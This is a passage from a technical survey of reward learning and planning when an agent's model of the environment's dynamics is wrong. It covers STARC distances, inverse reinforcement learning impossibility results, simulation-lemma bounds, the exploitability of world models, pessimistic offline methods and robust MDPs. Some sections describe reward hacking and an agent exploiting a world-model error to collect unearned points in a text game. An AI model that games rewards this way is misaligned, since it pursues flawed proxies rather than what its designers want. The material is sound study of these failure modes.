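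The theorem covers any behavioural model whose output doesn't change when the reward is redistributed under the model's own dynamics. If T1 ≠ T2, such a model can't guarantee a reward that has the same optimal policies as the true one under any T3, let alone the same full ranking of policies, even with unlimited data. By contrast, the Boltzmann-rational model still recovers the full ranking if the algorithm assumes the wrong noise level for the person, because that error only rescales the reward.

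The result extends to comparisons if people score clips by advantage, because advantages are also unaffected by redistribution. It doesn't extend to comparisons if they score only the events in a clip. If Ada compared a clip of a sound item with a clip of a faulty one in this way, her choices would depend directly on the 200-point gap and not on her belief about the fault rate.

### STARC distances

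The 2023 theorem requires an exact match, but Skalse and Abate acknowledged that nearly correct dynamics would presumably give a similar ranking. To examine this, they needed a way to measure how different two rewards are.

Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between the two lists of rewards, can be a very misleading measure of how much two reward functions differ, because it doesn't track how they rank policies. Multiplying a reward function by a million moves it very far without changing the ranking of any policies. Two reward functions that give +0.001 and −0.001 for some action, and zero for everything else, are very close but rank policies in opposite orders.

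Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, proposed a family of distances that avoid this. The version that Skalse and Abate use has three steps:

1. Among all the rewards that shaping and redistribution can produce from the original, take the one with the smallest Euclidean length.
2. Divide it by its length, so that scale no longer matters.
3. Do the same to the other reward, and take half the Euclidean distance between the results.

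The distance is 0 if the two rewards rank policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart, so 0.5 is roughly what an algorithm would get by guessing. The distance also limits how much an agent can lose. Suppose the agent switches from policy π₁ to policy π₂ because the learned reward R₂ ranks π₂ at least as high. With J₁ for expected return under the true reward R₁,

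J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂)

for some constant U that doesn't depend on the rewards. There is a matching lower bound on the worst loss, so a small distance is both necessary and sufficient for the worst loss to be a small share of the range between the best and worst policies. Because the first step uses the transition function, two rewards can be close in one environment and far apart in another.

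With this measure, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved a stronger negative result in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. If a behavioural model is unaffected by redistribution under its own dynamics, and T1 ≠ T2, then for any T3 and any discount factor, the model cannot guarantee an error below 0.5. This holds even if the transition functions T1 and T2 are arbitrarily close and differ for only one action in one state. The bound is 0.5 because, if two people behave identically but their rewards are a distance of 1 apart, any single estimate is at least 0.5 from one of those rewards.

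A guarantee here requires the error to stay below the threshold for every possible reward function, and the algorithm must also meet the threshold when its behavioural model is correct. The second requirement fails whenever an agent uses the learned reward in dynamics other than those the algorithm assumed. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) showed that even if the person and the algorithm are both right about the original environment, some rewards that explain the behaviour equally well are almost a distance of 1 apart in the new one. In one example, a person moves around a slippery grid where a step to the right may also drift up or down. Two rewards with the same average over the three possible results lead to the same behaviour there, but on a grid without slipping, one favours going right and the other left.

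The same standard also rules out much more ordinary errors. Skalse and Abate proved that no behavioural model in which behaviour varies continuously with reward can guarantee a distance below 1 if the observed policy is even slightly off. Two people with opposite but very weak preferences both act almost at random, so a tiny error in measuring their behaviour can confuse the two. Any estimate from finitely many observations contains such errors, so inverse reinforcement learning fails to meet this standard even when everyone is right about the dynamics.

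### A bound under stronger assumptions

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked a similar question in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* and were more optimistic. They describe the reward by a list of parameters θ and measure reward error by the squared Euclidean distance between the true and learned parameters. They measure how wrong the model of the person is by the KL divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the person's actual and assumed choice distributions.

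Hong and colleagues also find a bad worst case. When actions are continuous, they can construct, for any set of demonstrations, a hypothetical person who differs arbitrarily little from the assumed model in every state, but for whom the squared distance between the learned and true rewards is more than half the largest possible. This person is much more likely than the model predicts to take exactly the actions in the data, but only in bands so narrow that the overall divergence stays tiny. Real people are unlikely to behave like this, and Hong and colleagues treat the case as contrived.

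Their positive result assumes that the choice probabilities are strongly log-concave in θ. This means that the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards in every direction as the reward parameters change, with a curvature of at least some c > 0. They motivate this with a person who prefers chocolate to vanilla: making chocolate more rewarding should never make them switch. They also assume that a single reward fits the data best. The expected squared error in the reward is then at most 2/c times the average divergence. For a person with false beliefs about the dynamics, the divergence has a bound of its own, and combining the two gives

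expected squared error ≤ 4 |A| R_max Δ / (c (1 − γ)²)

where |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest possible reward, and Δ is the largest total difference between the next-state probabilities the person believes in and those the algorithm assumes. As Δ shrinks to zero, so does the error.

The bound on the squared error is linear in Δ, so halving Δ reduces the guaranteed distance by only about 30%. The bound also grows with the square of the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many steps ahead rewards matter, so raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes it 100 times looser.

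Reward inference was less fragile than this in Hong and colleagues' experiments. Simulated people in three grid worlds underestimated a 30% chance of slipping, and others misjudged the engine power in a game about landing a spacecraft. In both, the reward error shrank steadily as the assumed model got closer to the simulated person's behaviour. The researchers also collected landings from ten real people, who tended to crash because they didn't allow properly for gravity, and trained a policy to imitate them. The reward error again fell as the researchers moved the assumed model step by step from near-optimal play towards this imitation.

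These results are encouraging, but the algorithm had very little to learn. In the grid worlds, the only unknown was the reward for reaching the goal, and in the landing game, it was the position of the landing pad. With only one unknown number, there is little room for the kind of redistribution that made Ada look like Ben.

### Which distance matters

Skalse and Abate raise three objections to this analysis. First, two rewards can be close in Euclidean distance but have opposite rankings. Second, in most real problems, many rewards fit the data equally well. Third, they call strong log-concavity a "rather opaque" condition, since Hong and colleagues don't establish whether it usually holds. Hong and colleagues report that their simulated biases mostly satisfied the condition, but they also give a simple navigation problem that violates it.

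The last two objections are closely connected. If Ada's and Ben's rewards predict the same behaviour, the probabilities stay constant along the line between those rewards, so they can't curve downwards there. Assuming strong log-concavity therefore excludes the cases behind Skalse and Abate's theorem.

The objection to Euclidean distance is only partly convincing. Suppose an algorithm observes Ada and correctly assumes a 10% fault rate, but does not account for her belief that the rate is 11%. It must find rewards that make a run worth −1. One version chooses the smallest rewards that fit. Another is given the fact that a sound item is worth 21.

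| | Sound item | Faulty item | Run at 1% faults | Run at 10% faults | Run at 20% faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada's true reward | 21 | −179 | 19 | 1 | −19 |
| Smallest numbers that fit | −1.10 | −0.12 | −1.09 | −1 | −0.90 |
| Sound item known to be worth 21 | 21 | −199 | 18.8 | −1 | −23 |

Both estimates are at a STARC distance of 1 from the true reward on the original machine, because under both it is better not to run it. But the estimate in the last row describes Ada well. It leads to the wrong decision only for machines with fault rates between about 9.5% and 10.5%, where the decision is close anyway. The smallest-numbers estimate assigns slightly more reward to faulty items than to sound ones. Given a choice between a machine that makes only sound items and one that makes only faulty ones, an agent with this reward would choose the faulty items, losing Ada 200 points on each.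 Euclidean distance distinguishes the two estimates, unlike the STARC distance on the original machine.

Hong and colleagues chose their distance measure partly because the learned reward may be meant for an environment not yet specified. They acknowledge that some environments would amplify even a small disagreement, so their bound doesn't limit an agent's performance loss there. Viano and colleagues (2021) studied inverse reinforcement learning under mismatched dynamics and bounded the performance loss directly.

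Observing a person under several dynamics can help. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers people whose behaviour under every transition function in a given set fits a single reward close to their true one. The learned reward then transfers about as well as the person's own behaviour does, apart from the usual sampling error. The paper's example is a person who is noisier or more consistent than the algorithm assumes, but some false beliefs also meet this condition. If Ada adds one percentage point to every machine's fault rate, then with every machine she acts like a well-informed person who values sound items at 19 and faulty ones at −181. An algorithm that observed her with machines of different fault rates could learn those nearly correct values.

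### When the algorithm has to guess the state

Zolnouri and Cayci study a setting where, unlike in the earlier cases, the person's beliefs are correct. The algorithm instead uses an inaccurate model of the dynamics to estimate the hidden state. Errors can build up because each estimate depends on the one before.

Their analysis requires the environment to forget its past quickly enough. Let κ_P be the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions from any two states under the same action, and κ_Φ the smallest overlap between the observations that any two states produce. The condition is

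α = (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) < 1

The expected error in the state estimate then levels off at no more than 1/(1 − α) times the error added at each step. In simulations with 20 hidden states, the error rose at first and then stayed roughly constant. But the condition does not hold when harm is permanent. For example, if a fallen robot stays down and a standing one can stay up, their next-state distributions may not overlap, so κ_P would be 0 and α at least 1.

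Their bound on the reward error includes a term that more comparisons can't reduce. This term is of order √ε, where ε is the average error in the state estimates. It dominates after on the order of 1/ε comparisons, and improving the model is then more useful than collecting more labels. Because this is an upper bound, the actual error may keep falling past that point. The bound is also very loose for long clips, because one of its constants grows exponentially with clip length.

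A separate experiment with up to 50,000 synthetic comparisons showed the same general pattern. Reward error fell with more comparisons and was generally larger when the state estimates were worse. However, Zolnouri and Cayci added the estimation errors directly instead of running a learned model. Their main error measure also gives the same mistake more weight when ε is larger, by a factor of up to 2.7 over the range they tested. In Euclidean distance, the pattern was weaker and some curves crossed.

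### From worst cases to typical ones

In their theorem, Skalse and Abate fix the error in the dynamics and then look for a reward that makes it disastrous. For a designer, though, the person's reward is usually fixed, and better information can reduce the error. In Ada's case, the algorithm's advice about the original machine becomes correct once her belief is within half a percentage point of the truth. In general, a belief that is off by δ changes the estimated value of a run by δ times the gap between the two outcomes, so it reverses the decision only if the true value of a run is smaller than that.

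This also limits the damage on the original machine. A wrong decision there loses Ada 1 point per step, although single items are worth up to 179 points in either direction. The STARC distance is at its maximum because it measures the loss relative to the gap between the best and worst policies, which is also only 1 point per step.

The theorem shows that more accurate dynamics can't provide a general guarantee unless we also know something about the person's rewards. It doesn't estimate how often small errors cause serious harm. The decisions most at risk are those where a large benefit narrowly outweighs a small chance of disaster, or the reverse, and these are common in safety work. If an accident reduces reward by a million points, an error of one in a million in its probability changes the expected reward by one point.

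Skalse and Abate suggest limiting the set of rewards the algorithm considers. If the algorithm always chooses from this set, the behavioural model tolerates the error for every reward in it, and the set has a 95% chance of containing the true reward, then the learned reward has at least a 95% chance of being close to the true one. Choosing the set is difficult. An impossibility result by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) shows that learning the person's beliefs together with their goals still requires such assumptions. One natural option is to prefer simple rewards, but in the machine example this would favour Ben's flat dislike of noise over Ada's strong concern about faulty items.

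## Planning with a learned reward in an inaccurate world model

Errors about the dynamics can distort the reward an agent learns and can also lead it to plan badly. To isolate the effect on planning, suppose at first that the reward is correct.

### How small errors compound

Let d be the model's total variation error, the largest share of probability that it places on the wrong next states after any action. If d is 0.01, a simulated step goes wrong at most 1% of the time. The chance that a rollout gets through t steps without a wrong step is then at least 0.99^t, which is about 90% for 10 steps and 37% for 100.

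The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, limits how far such errors can distort the value of a policy. For rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor γ and an effective horizon h = 1/(1 − γ), the standard version is

|true value − value in the model| ≤ γ d h²

The horizon appears squared because an error can happen at any of roughly h steps, and each error can affect the reward at roughly h later steps. With d = 0.01 and a horizon of 10, the limit is 0.9 out of a maximum return of 10. With a horizon of 100, the limit is 99 out of 100, which guarantees almost nothing.

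Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that this version overcounts. It adds a fresh 1% error at every step, although a rollout that has already gone wrong can't go wrong a second time. They tracked the share of probability that is still correct and derived the smallest possible limit:

B = h − h / (1 + (h − 1)d)

For a horizon of 100, B is about 50 instead of 99. The limit is exact for a robot that stays in a rewarding state forever in reality but leaves it with probability d at each step in the model. In effect, the model makes this robot more short-sighted than its designer intended.

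An agent that plans in the model can lose up to twice this amount, because the model's estimate may be too low by B for the best policy and too high by B for the chosen one. With d = 0.01, the maximum loss is about 1.7 of the 10 points available at a horizon of 10, and nearly all of the 100 points available at a horizon of 100.

### Why optimisation finds the errors

An agent that picks the policy with the highest predicted return tends to pick one whose return the model overestimates. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) explain in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* that ordinary training makes a model accurate on average over its data, but the agent's success depends on the model's accuracy along the path the agent chooses. A model can be right 99% of the time and still be wrong about one crucial transition that the agent learns to use repeatedly.

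They make this precise by imagining an agent whose reward at each step is the size of the model's error at that step. The model's error in estimating any policy's return is at most a constant times the highest return this agent could earn in the real environment. The same idea suggests improving the model with data collected by such an agent. On a simulated pendulum, a related method raised the model's average error from 0.055 to 0.076 but cut the error in the most sensitive region from 0.178 to 0.081.

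Dann and colleagues then trained policies entirely inside learned simulators and tested them in the original tasks, which were also physics simulations. Policies trained in a conventionally trained simulator failed in three of the four tasks, while policies trained in a simulator built with the error-seeking method came close to the best possible return in all four.

World model errors can also make bad policies look better than they are. *GroundedDream* (2026) compared robot policies in world models and in a conventional simulator. Two of the world models consistently overestimated success, especially for the weaker policies, which narrowed the apparent gap between weak and strong policies. One likely cause is that such models are trained on many successful demonstrations but few failures.

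When an agent is rewarded because of an error in its world model, it can go on to try similar actions. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) describes a text game in which a language model served as the world model. When the agent tried to dance in a closet, the simulated game returned a message that dancing was impossible there but still awarded ten points. The agent treated the points as evidence and tried singing next.

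Exploitation doesn't always happen. In *Dream-MPC* (2026), predicted and actual returns stayed close when the task was to swing up a two-link arm. The paper tentatively explains that the agent predicted only a few steps ahead and replanned after every step, so errors had little time to build up.

### When a model reverses a ranking

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* asks whether a world model can be wrong without ever misleading an agent about which of two policies is better. For a given reward and set of policies, it calls two transition functions exploitable if at least one pair of policies in the set has opposite rankings under the two functions.

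In an illustrative example, a robot has two parcels to deliver, each worth 4 points if it arrives. A policy consists of two numbers, the probability x of attempting the first delivery and the probability y of attempting the second. Attempts succeed 75% of the time for the first parcel and 25% for the second, but in the model both rates are 50%. Without discounting, the true value of a policy is 3x + y, and its value in the model is 2x + 2y. Always attempting only the first delivery is worth 3 in reality and 2 in the model. Always attempting the second delivery and attempting the first one 50% of the time is worth 2.5 in reality and 3 in the model, so the two policies rank in the opposite order in the model.

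The general proof compares the gradients of the two value functions. A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the policy raises its value fastest. Here it is (3, 1) in reality and (2, 2) in the model. Because these point in different directions, some change to the policy raises one value and lowers the other. For example, the robot could reduce x slightly and raise y by twice as much. A small step in that direction and a small step in the opposite direction give two policies. The first has the higher value in the model, and the second has the higher value in reality.

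This argument fails only if the two gradients point the same way at every policy in some region. A policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities, so its behaviour in any small region determines its behaviour everywhere. Gradients that point the same way throughout one region must therefore do so at every policy, and the two rankings are identical.

The theorem assumes that the policy set contains an open set, meaning that it includes some policy and every policy close enough to that one. It also assumes that neither the model nor reality makes all the policies equally good. Under these assumptions, the model either ranks every policy exactly as reality does or reverses at least one pair. A model can rank every policy correctly and still be inaccurate. If the robot's model halved both true success rates, its largest error would grow from 25 to 37.5 percentage points,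 but its values would be 1.5x + 0.5y and its ranking would be perfect.

Reversals occur even among near-optimal policies, not just among poor ones that no sensible training method would produce. The theorem applies here because the policies whose return is within any fixed distance of the best include an open set. It also applies to nearly deterministic policies. In the parcel example, the best policy attempts both deliveries. Lowering y to 0.98 gives a true value of 3.98 and a model value of 3.96, while lowering x to 0.99 instead gives a true value of 3.97 and a model value of 3.98. Both policies are almost optimal, but the model ranks them in the wrong order.

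That reversal makes a difference of only a hundredth of a point in reality. The best policy is the same in the model as in the world, so a robot that optimised fully in this model would do no harm. The theorem guarantees that a reversed pair exists, but not that an optimiser will find it or that the difference matters. It also covers only finite numbers of states and actions, so it doesn't directly apply to a robot arm with continuous positions.

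### The relation to reward hacking

The definition adapts the one Skalse, Howe and colleagues gave for reward hacking in 2022, exchanging the roles of reward and dynamics. In their definition, two reward functions are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders in the same environment. The 2022 proof relied on a policy's value being linear in the reward. Value isn't linear in the transition probabilities, so the new proof uses the gradient argument, which covers both cases.

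Every case of exploitation implies a case of hacking. Suppose that, under the original reward, policy A is better in the real environment and policy B is better in the model. Define a new reward for each state-action pair as how much more often B visits that pair than A does in the real environment. Under this new reward, B scores higher than A in the real environment, so the two rewards form a hackable pair.

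The reverse doesn't hold. For example, one reward function might reward pressing a red button and another pressing a blue one, whatever the state. The two functions rank an agent that always presses red and one that always presses blue in opposite orders. But no error about the dynamics can reverse either ranking, because the reward depends only on which button is pressed.

The two problems also differ when the agent chooses from a finite list of policies. Under mild conditions, there is always an imperfect reward that treats some unequal policies as equal but never reverses the order of any two. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows by counterexample that the same guarantee doesn't always hold for dynamics. However, in that counterexample every possible model ranks the three available policies correctly, so the lack of a guarantee does no harm there.

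### The safe horizon

Since tiny reversals are nearly unavoidable, a more useful question is when large ones can occur. The paper calls a model e-exploitable if it reverses a pair whose values differ by more than e both in reality and in the model. For this to happen, the model's errors about the two policies must add up to more than 2e. Each error is at most B, so no such reversal is possible if B ≤ e. Solving B = e for the horizon gives

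H = [(1 + e) + √((1 − e)² + 4e/d)] / 2

If the agent's effective horizon is at most H, the model can't reverse any pair by more than e. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a tolerance of e = 1:

| Model error d | Calculation | Safe horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | (2 + √400) / 2 | 11 steps |
| 0.0001 | (2 + √40,000) / 2 | 101 steps |

A hundredfold improvement in the model therefore allows a horizon only about ten times longer. A simpler rule, which is slightly stricter than necessary, is to keep the horizon below √(e/d).

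The result depends on keeping the tolerance fixed at one point while the total return grows. If the designer instead tolerates reversals of up to a tenth of the maximum return, the formula for B gives a safe horizon of 1 + 1/(9d). This horizon is about 12 steps for d = 0.01 and 1,112 for d = 0.0001, so it grows almost in proportion to 1/d as the model becomes more accurate.

Rare disasters make the safe horizon much shorter, because the tolerance e is a fraction of the full range of rewards. If the reward at each step can run from −100 for a fall to 6 for an arrival, a tolerance of one point means e = 1/106. With d = 0.01, the safe horizon is then 1.6 steps.

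No better general formula is possible using only e and d. Suppose a robot earns 1 point per step while it stands on a ledge. One way of standing is safe, and the other has a 1% chance per step of a permanent fall, but the model confuses the two. Over 11 steps, the safe stance is worth 11 points and the risky one 10, so the reversal is exactly 1 point.

Most models' errors do less harm than the worst case. In two small examples from the paper, with a horizon of 10, the largest reversals were 0.66 and 4.35, compared with the formula's upper bounds of 8.79 and 8.52. Planning beyond H removes the guarantee, but the plan may still succeed.

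### Pessimism and its price

Designers rarely know the total variation error, which is the model's worst error anywhere, so many methods try to estimate where the model is unreliable and keep the agent away from those places. This is most important in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience and can't check its predictions. An agent that can still explore may benefit from optimism about unfamiliar actions, because trying them produces data. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that with fixed data, optimism just leads the agent to choose poorly understood actions and fail when it takes them.

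Two methods from 2020 set the pattern. MOPO, by Yu and colleagues, subtracts a penalty from the reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general form as

adjusted reward = r(s, a) − λ u(s, a)

where u estimates the model's uncertainty about taking action a in state s, and λ sets how much caution to apply. A common estimate is the disagreement within an ensemble, which is a group of models trained separately on the same data. The original MOPO used the largest spread that any one model in the ensemble predicted for the next state. MOReL, by Kidambi and colleagues, blocks the unknown instead. If a simulated rollout enters a region where the uncertainty is too high, it moves to an artificial bad state and stays there.

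*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines the two approaches, with penalties in familiar regions and a cut-off outside them. Under its assumptions, the agent's loss is at most twice the total penalty that the best policy would incur, so pessimism can greatly reduce the agent's return only if the best policy leaves the familiar regions. *WOMBET* (2026) applies a penalty while the agent plans, so that the agent maximises a lower bound on its true return.

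The lower bound holds only if the penalty is large enough to cover the model's real error. Models trained on the same data can make the same mistake, in which case their predictions agree and the penalty is small despite the error. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) notes that poor uncertainty estimates often harm performance, and tries to include uncertainty about the dynamics in the agent's objective rather than penalising one action at a time. Robust control instead plans for the worst dynamics in a stated set.

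The ledge example shows how caution can reduce the robot's return. Suppose the robot has no data on a ledge, and its model predicts that the ledge is safe. By the model's estimate, crossing is worth 6 and the road is worth 2, so any penalty above 4 makes the robot take the road. If the true chance of a fall is 30%, crossing is worth −25.8, and the penalty raises the return by 27.8 points. If the ledge is safe, the penalty lowers the return by 4 points per trip, and the robot never collects the evidence that would remove the penalty. A robot that maximised its average return would cross if it thought there was less than about a 13% chance that the ledge was one with a 30% chance of a fall.

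A stronger penalty has a similar effect in experiments with a model of a four-legged robot. In *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026), raising the penalty strength λ narrowed the gap between the policy's reward in the world model and its reward in a conventional simulator, but also lowered its reward in the world model.

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, question whether pessimism should be the default. Their simplest example has two slot machines, with recorded data for only one, which pays out half the time. If the penalty for pessimism is large enough, the agent plays that machine on all 100 turns, even if the other always pays. They instead train an agent to do well on average across an ensemble of plausible models and to adapt as it acts. This agent tries the unknown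 machine and then settles on the better one. It does slightly worse than the cautious agent if the unknown machine is bad, and much better if it is good.

Across 33 standard datasets, the method roughly matched leading pessimistic ones and set new records on seven. It did best where the recorded behaviour was poor, or of medium quality with moderately broad coverage. It used simulated rollouts of 64 to 512 steps, far longer than usual. Long rollouts helped because the agent relied less on its estimate of the return after the last simulated step, which tends to be too high. As a precaution, the method still ends a rollout when the model's uncertainty passes a threshold. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, describes how to set such thresholds as an open question, because a strict one discards useful experience and a loose one admits states the model can't predict.

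Exploration suits the slot machines because a bad turn loses at most one payout, but a robot that tests an unknown ledge may fall and be too damaged to try again. Pessimism makes most sense when mistakes are irreversible and a safe alternative exists.

### When the reward is wrong too

In practice, an agent that learns from people has errors in both its reward and its model, and the simulation lemma covers both. If the reward is off by up to 0.05 per step, d is 0.01 and the horizon is 10, Lobel and Parr's formula limits the total error to 1.28 points. The separate limits are 0.50 for the reward error and 0.83 for the model error. The combined limit is slightly less than their sum because a reward error can't add to the damage once the rollout has gone completely wrong.

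More data may not reduce errors in the learned reward and the learned dynamics equally. In *On Training in Imagination*, Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) trained networks to copy a randomly generated environment. Ten times as much data cut the squared error by about 89% for the reward but only about 22% for the dynamics, perhaps because a reward is one number and a state has many. However, the reward data in this experiment were correct, and human feedback often isn't. Timor and colleagues also proved that random errors in the reward average out over many rollouts, while systematic errors don't. Inferring a dislike of tiles from somebody's false belief about spills is a systematic error.

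Two errors that are harmless alone can be dangerous together. On a ledge with a 30% chance of a fall, suppose the model underestimates the risk and the learned reward understates how bad a fall is:

| | Chance of a fall in the model | Learned value of a fall | Estimated value of the ledge | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 30% | −100 | −25.8 | Road |
| Wrong model only | 5% | −100 | 0.7 | Road |
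| Wrong reward only | 30% | −20 | −1.8 | Road |
| Both wrong | 5% | −20 | 4.7 | Ledge |

Engineers who tested each component with a perfect version of the other would see the right choice both times. *Puzzle it Out* (2026) points out that pessimism can also compound an error, because an uncertainty penalty further lowers a learned reward that is already too low. Its method leaves the reward unchanged and trains less often on uncertain rollouts.

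Errors in the reward can also cancel errors in the world model. Talvitie (2018), in *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model*, studied a simple shooting game in which the world model drew explosions incorrectly. The game's correct reward function gave points only for properly drawn explosions, so many simulated hits earned nothing and planning failed. Talvitie also trained a reward function to give the faulty images, which the real game never produces, the points that the real game awarded for the same actions. Planning with this reward worked about as well as planning with a perfect model.

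If a learner uses the same wrong model to interpret feedback and to plan, the errors can cancel by accident. Suppose the model doubles every chance of a fall, and the person knows the true chances. The person values a ledge with a 30% chance of a fall at −25.8. The learner solves 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × f = −25.8 and concludes that a fall is worth −47 instead of −100. When it plans, the doubled risk makes up for the understated harm, so it values every ledge as the person does. For a ledge with a 5% chance of a fall, it estimates 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × (−47) = 0.7, which is correct, and takes the road.

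Suppose engineers correct the model but keep the learned reward. The estimate for the 5% ledge becomes 0.95 × 6 + 0.05 × (−47) = 3.35, and the robot crosses. The more accurate model makes the robot less safe because the old model's error had offset an error in the reward. To avoid this, the engineers would have to reinterpret the original feedback using the corrected model.

An uncertainty penalty can hide a bad reward in the same way. When the person wrongly trusted a dangerous ledge, the robot learned that falling was worth +6, the same as arriving. A penalty of 5 for unfamiliar ground would still keep the robot on the road, and its behaviour would look sensible. As the robot gathered data about the ledge, the penalty would shrink, and it would start crossing the ledge even though its model now gave the correct probability of falling.

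## Robust control: planning for the worst plausible dynamics

An uncertainty penalty lowers the score of individual actions whose consequences the world model may predict incorrectly. Robust control handles the same problem more systematically. The designer specifies a set of plausible dynamics, and the planner looks for the policy with the best worst-case outcome across that set.

### Controllers with no margin for error

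A weakness in optimal control made the need for robust control clear. The LQG (linear-quadratic-Gaussian) regulator is a standard design for keeping a system near a target despite noise. A filter estimates the system's state from noisy measurements, and a controller turns that estimate into a command. Together they are optimal if the model of the system is right. Engineers knew that the controller alone, given perfect measurements, tolerates a twofold error in how strongly the system responds to commands. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that the full regulator is not guaranteed to tolerate an error of any size.

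The proof is a counterexample with two state variables. Suppose the real system responds m times as strongly as the model predicts. Let q be the penalty on deviations from the target, relative to the cost of control, and let σ be the strength of outside disturbances, relative to measurement noise. With f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ), the system can be stable only if

1 − (d + f − 4) / (2df) < m < 1 + 1/(df)

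If q and σ are both 60, then f and d are both 10, and the system becomes unstable once its response is 1% stronger than the model predicts. If q and σ are both 9,600, an error of 0.01% is enough. Raising either q or σ makes this design more fragile, although engineers had often raised them to make designs less sensitive to errors. Doyle concluded that designers have to test the margins of each design.

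### The best worst case

A robust Markov decision process replaces the single transition function with an uncertainty set U of possible ones. The aim is to find the policy π that achieves

max over π of [ min over T in U of the expected return of π under T ]

Robust control is a game in which the agent chooses a policy and an imaginary opponent, usually called nature, chooses the dynamics that are worst for the agent. Most chapters of Grand-Clément's *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to the field, treat the transition probabilities as uncertain and the rewards as known.

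For arbitrary sets the game can be very hard to solve. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, showed that it becomes manageable if the set is rectangular. This means that nature's choice of probabilities for one state and action doesn't restrict its choice for any other. The planner can then work backwards, one step at a time:

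V(s) = max over a of [ min over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′) (r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)) ]

In Iyengar's tests on random problems with 500 states, the robust calculation took just under twice as long as the ordinary one. With 2,000 states it took nearly five times as long.

The ledge example, with its correct rewards, needs only one step of this calculation. Suppose the chance of a fall is 2% in the model, but the designer thinks anything from 0 to 10% is plausible.

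| | Value at the best estimate | Value in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Ledge | 0.98 × 6 + 0.02 × (−100) = 3.9 | 0.90 × 6 + 0.10 × (−100) = −4.6 |
| Road | 2 | 2 |

An ordinary planner crosses the ledge and a robust one takes the road. The robust planner would cross only if the top of the range were below about 3.8%.

The shape of the set matters as much as its size. *Statistical Convergence of Transformer Encoder-Accelerated Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a common type, R-contamination, in which nature can send the agent to any state with probability R. The worst case is then (1 − R) times the ordinary expected value plus R times the value of the worst state. With R = 0.05, the ledge's value drops to 0.95 × 3.9 − 5 = −1.3. But the road's value drops to 0.95 × 2 − 5 = −3.1, because nature can make the robot fall from there too, so the robot still crosses the ledge. In a one-step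 choice, the same formula applies to every option, so this set never changes which is best. To protect the robot, the set has to be wider where the dynamics are less well known.

### Building the set from data

A designer can base the set on past observations. In a 2013 paper also called *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem use them to derive a region that contains the true parameters with a chosen probability, such as 95%, and then find the policy whose worst-case performance across that region is best. Nilim and El Ghaoui warn against giving each transition probability its own interval, because these intervals can represent statistical uncertainty poorly and produce very conservative policies.

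Iyengar compared robust and ordinary policies in simulated problems about when to stop a random process. With a 95% confidence set, the robust policy's return was about 15% lower than the ordinary policy's if the estimated model was exactly right, but its worst-case return was more than 2.5 times as high. Iyengar suggests that the two policies differed in only a few critical states, and describes the experiments as preliminary.

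Rectangularity can add pessimism. Iyengar gives the example of an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others, which are blue or green in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball, says whether it is green, and later reveals its colour. The chance of red is 1/3, but a rectangular set allows a different urn at each stage. If the first urn has no blue balls, the chance that the ball isn't green is 1/3. If the second has no green balls, the chance that a ball known not to be green is red is also 1/3. The worst-case chance of red is therefore 1/9, which no single urn of this kind could produce. A robust planner would then value a prize of 90 points for red at 10 points instead of 30. *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty* (2026) notes that this problem can be serious in large environments, where every state and action gets its own worst case.

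### An expert in a different world

In *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, Viano, Huang and colleagues (2021) applied worst-case planning to a learner that must infer the reward. One of their examples is a self-driving car that learns from demonstrations given in a car with different technical characteristics.

The expert and the learner share states, actions and the true reward, but the expert acts under dynamics T^E and the learner under T^L. The expert has no false beliefs and acts optimally in their own environment. The learner knows T^L and how often the expert visits each state, but not T^E or the reward. It looks for a policy that visits each state as often as the expert does and is otherwise as random as possible, and a reward that would explain that policy. The reward depends only on the state, because how good an action is depends on the dynamics.

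The theorem compares this learner with one whose expert demonstrated in the learner's own environment:

lost return ≤ γ × R_max / (1 − γ)² × d

R_max is the largest absolute reward. To get the l1 distance d, add up the absolute differences between the next-state probabilities for each state and action, and take the largest total. For rewards between 0 and 1 and d = 0.01:

| Discount factor | Limit on lost return | Largest possible return |
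|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 × 1 / 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 × 1 / 0.0001 × 0.01 = 99 | 100 |

The standard simulation lemma gives the same limits for a total variation error of 0.01. An l1 distance of 0.01 is a smaller mismatch, however, because the two environments then assign at most 0.5% of the probability differently.

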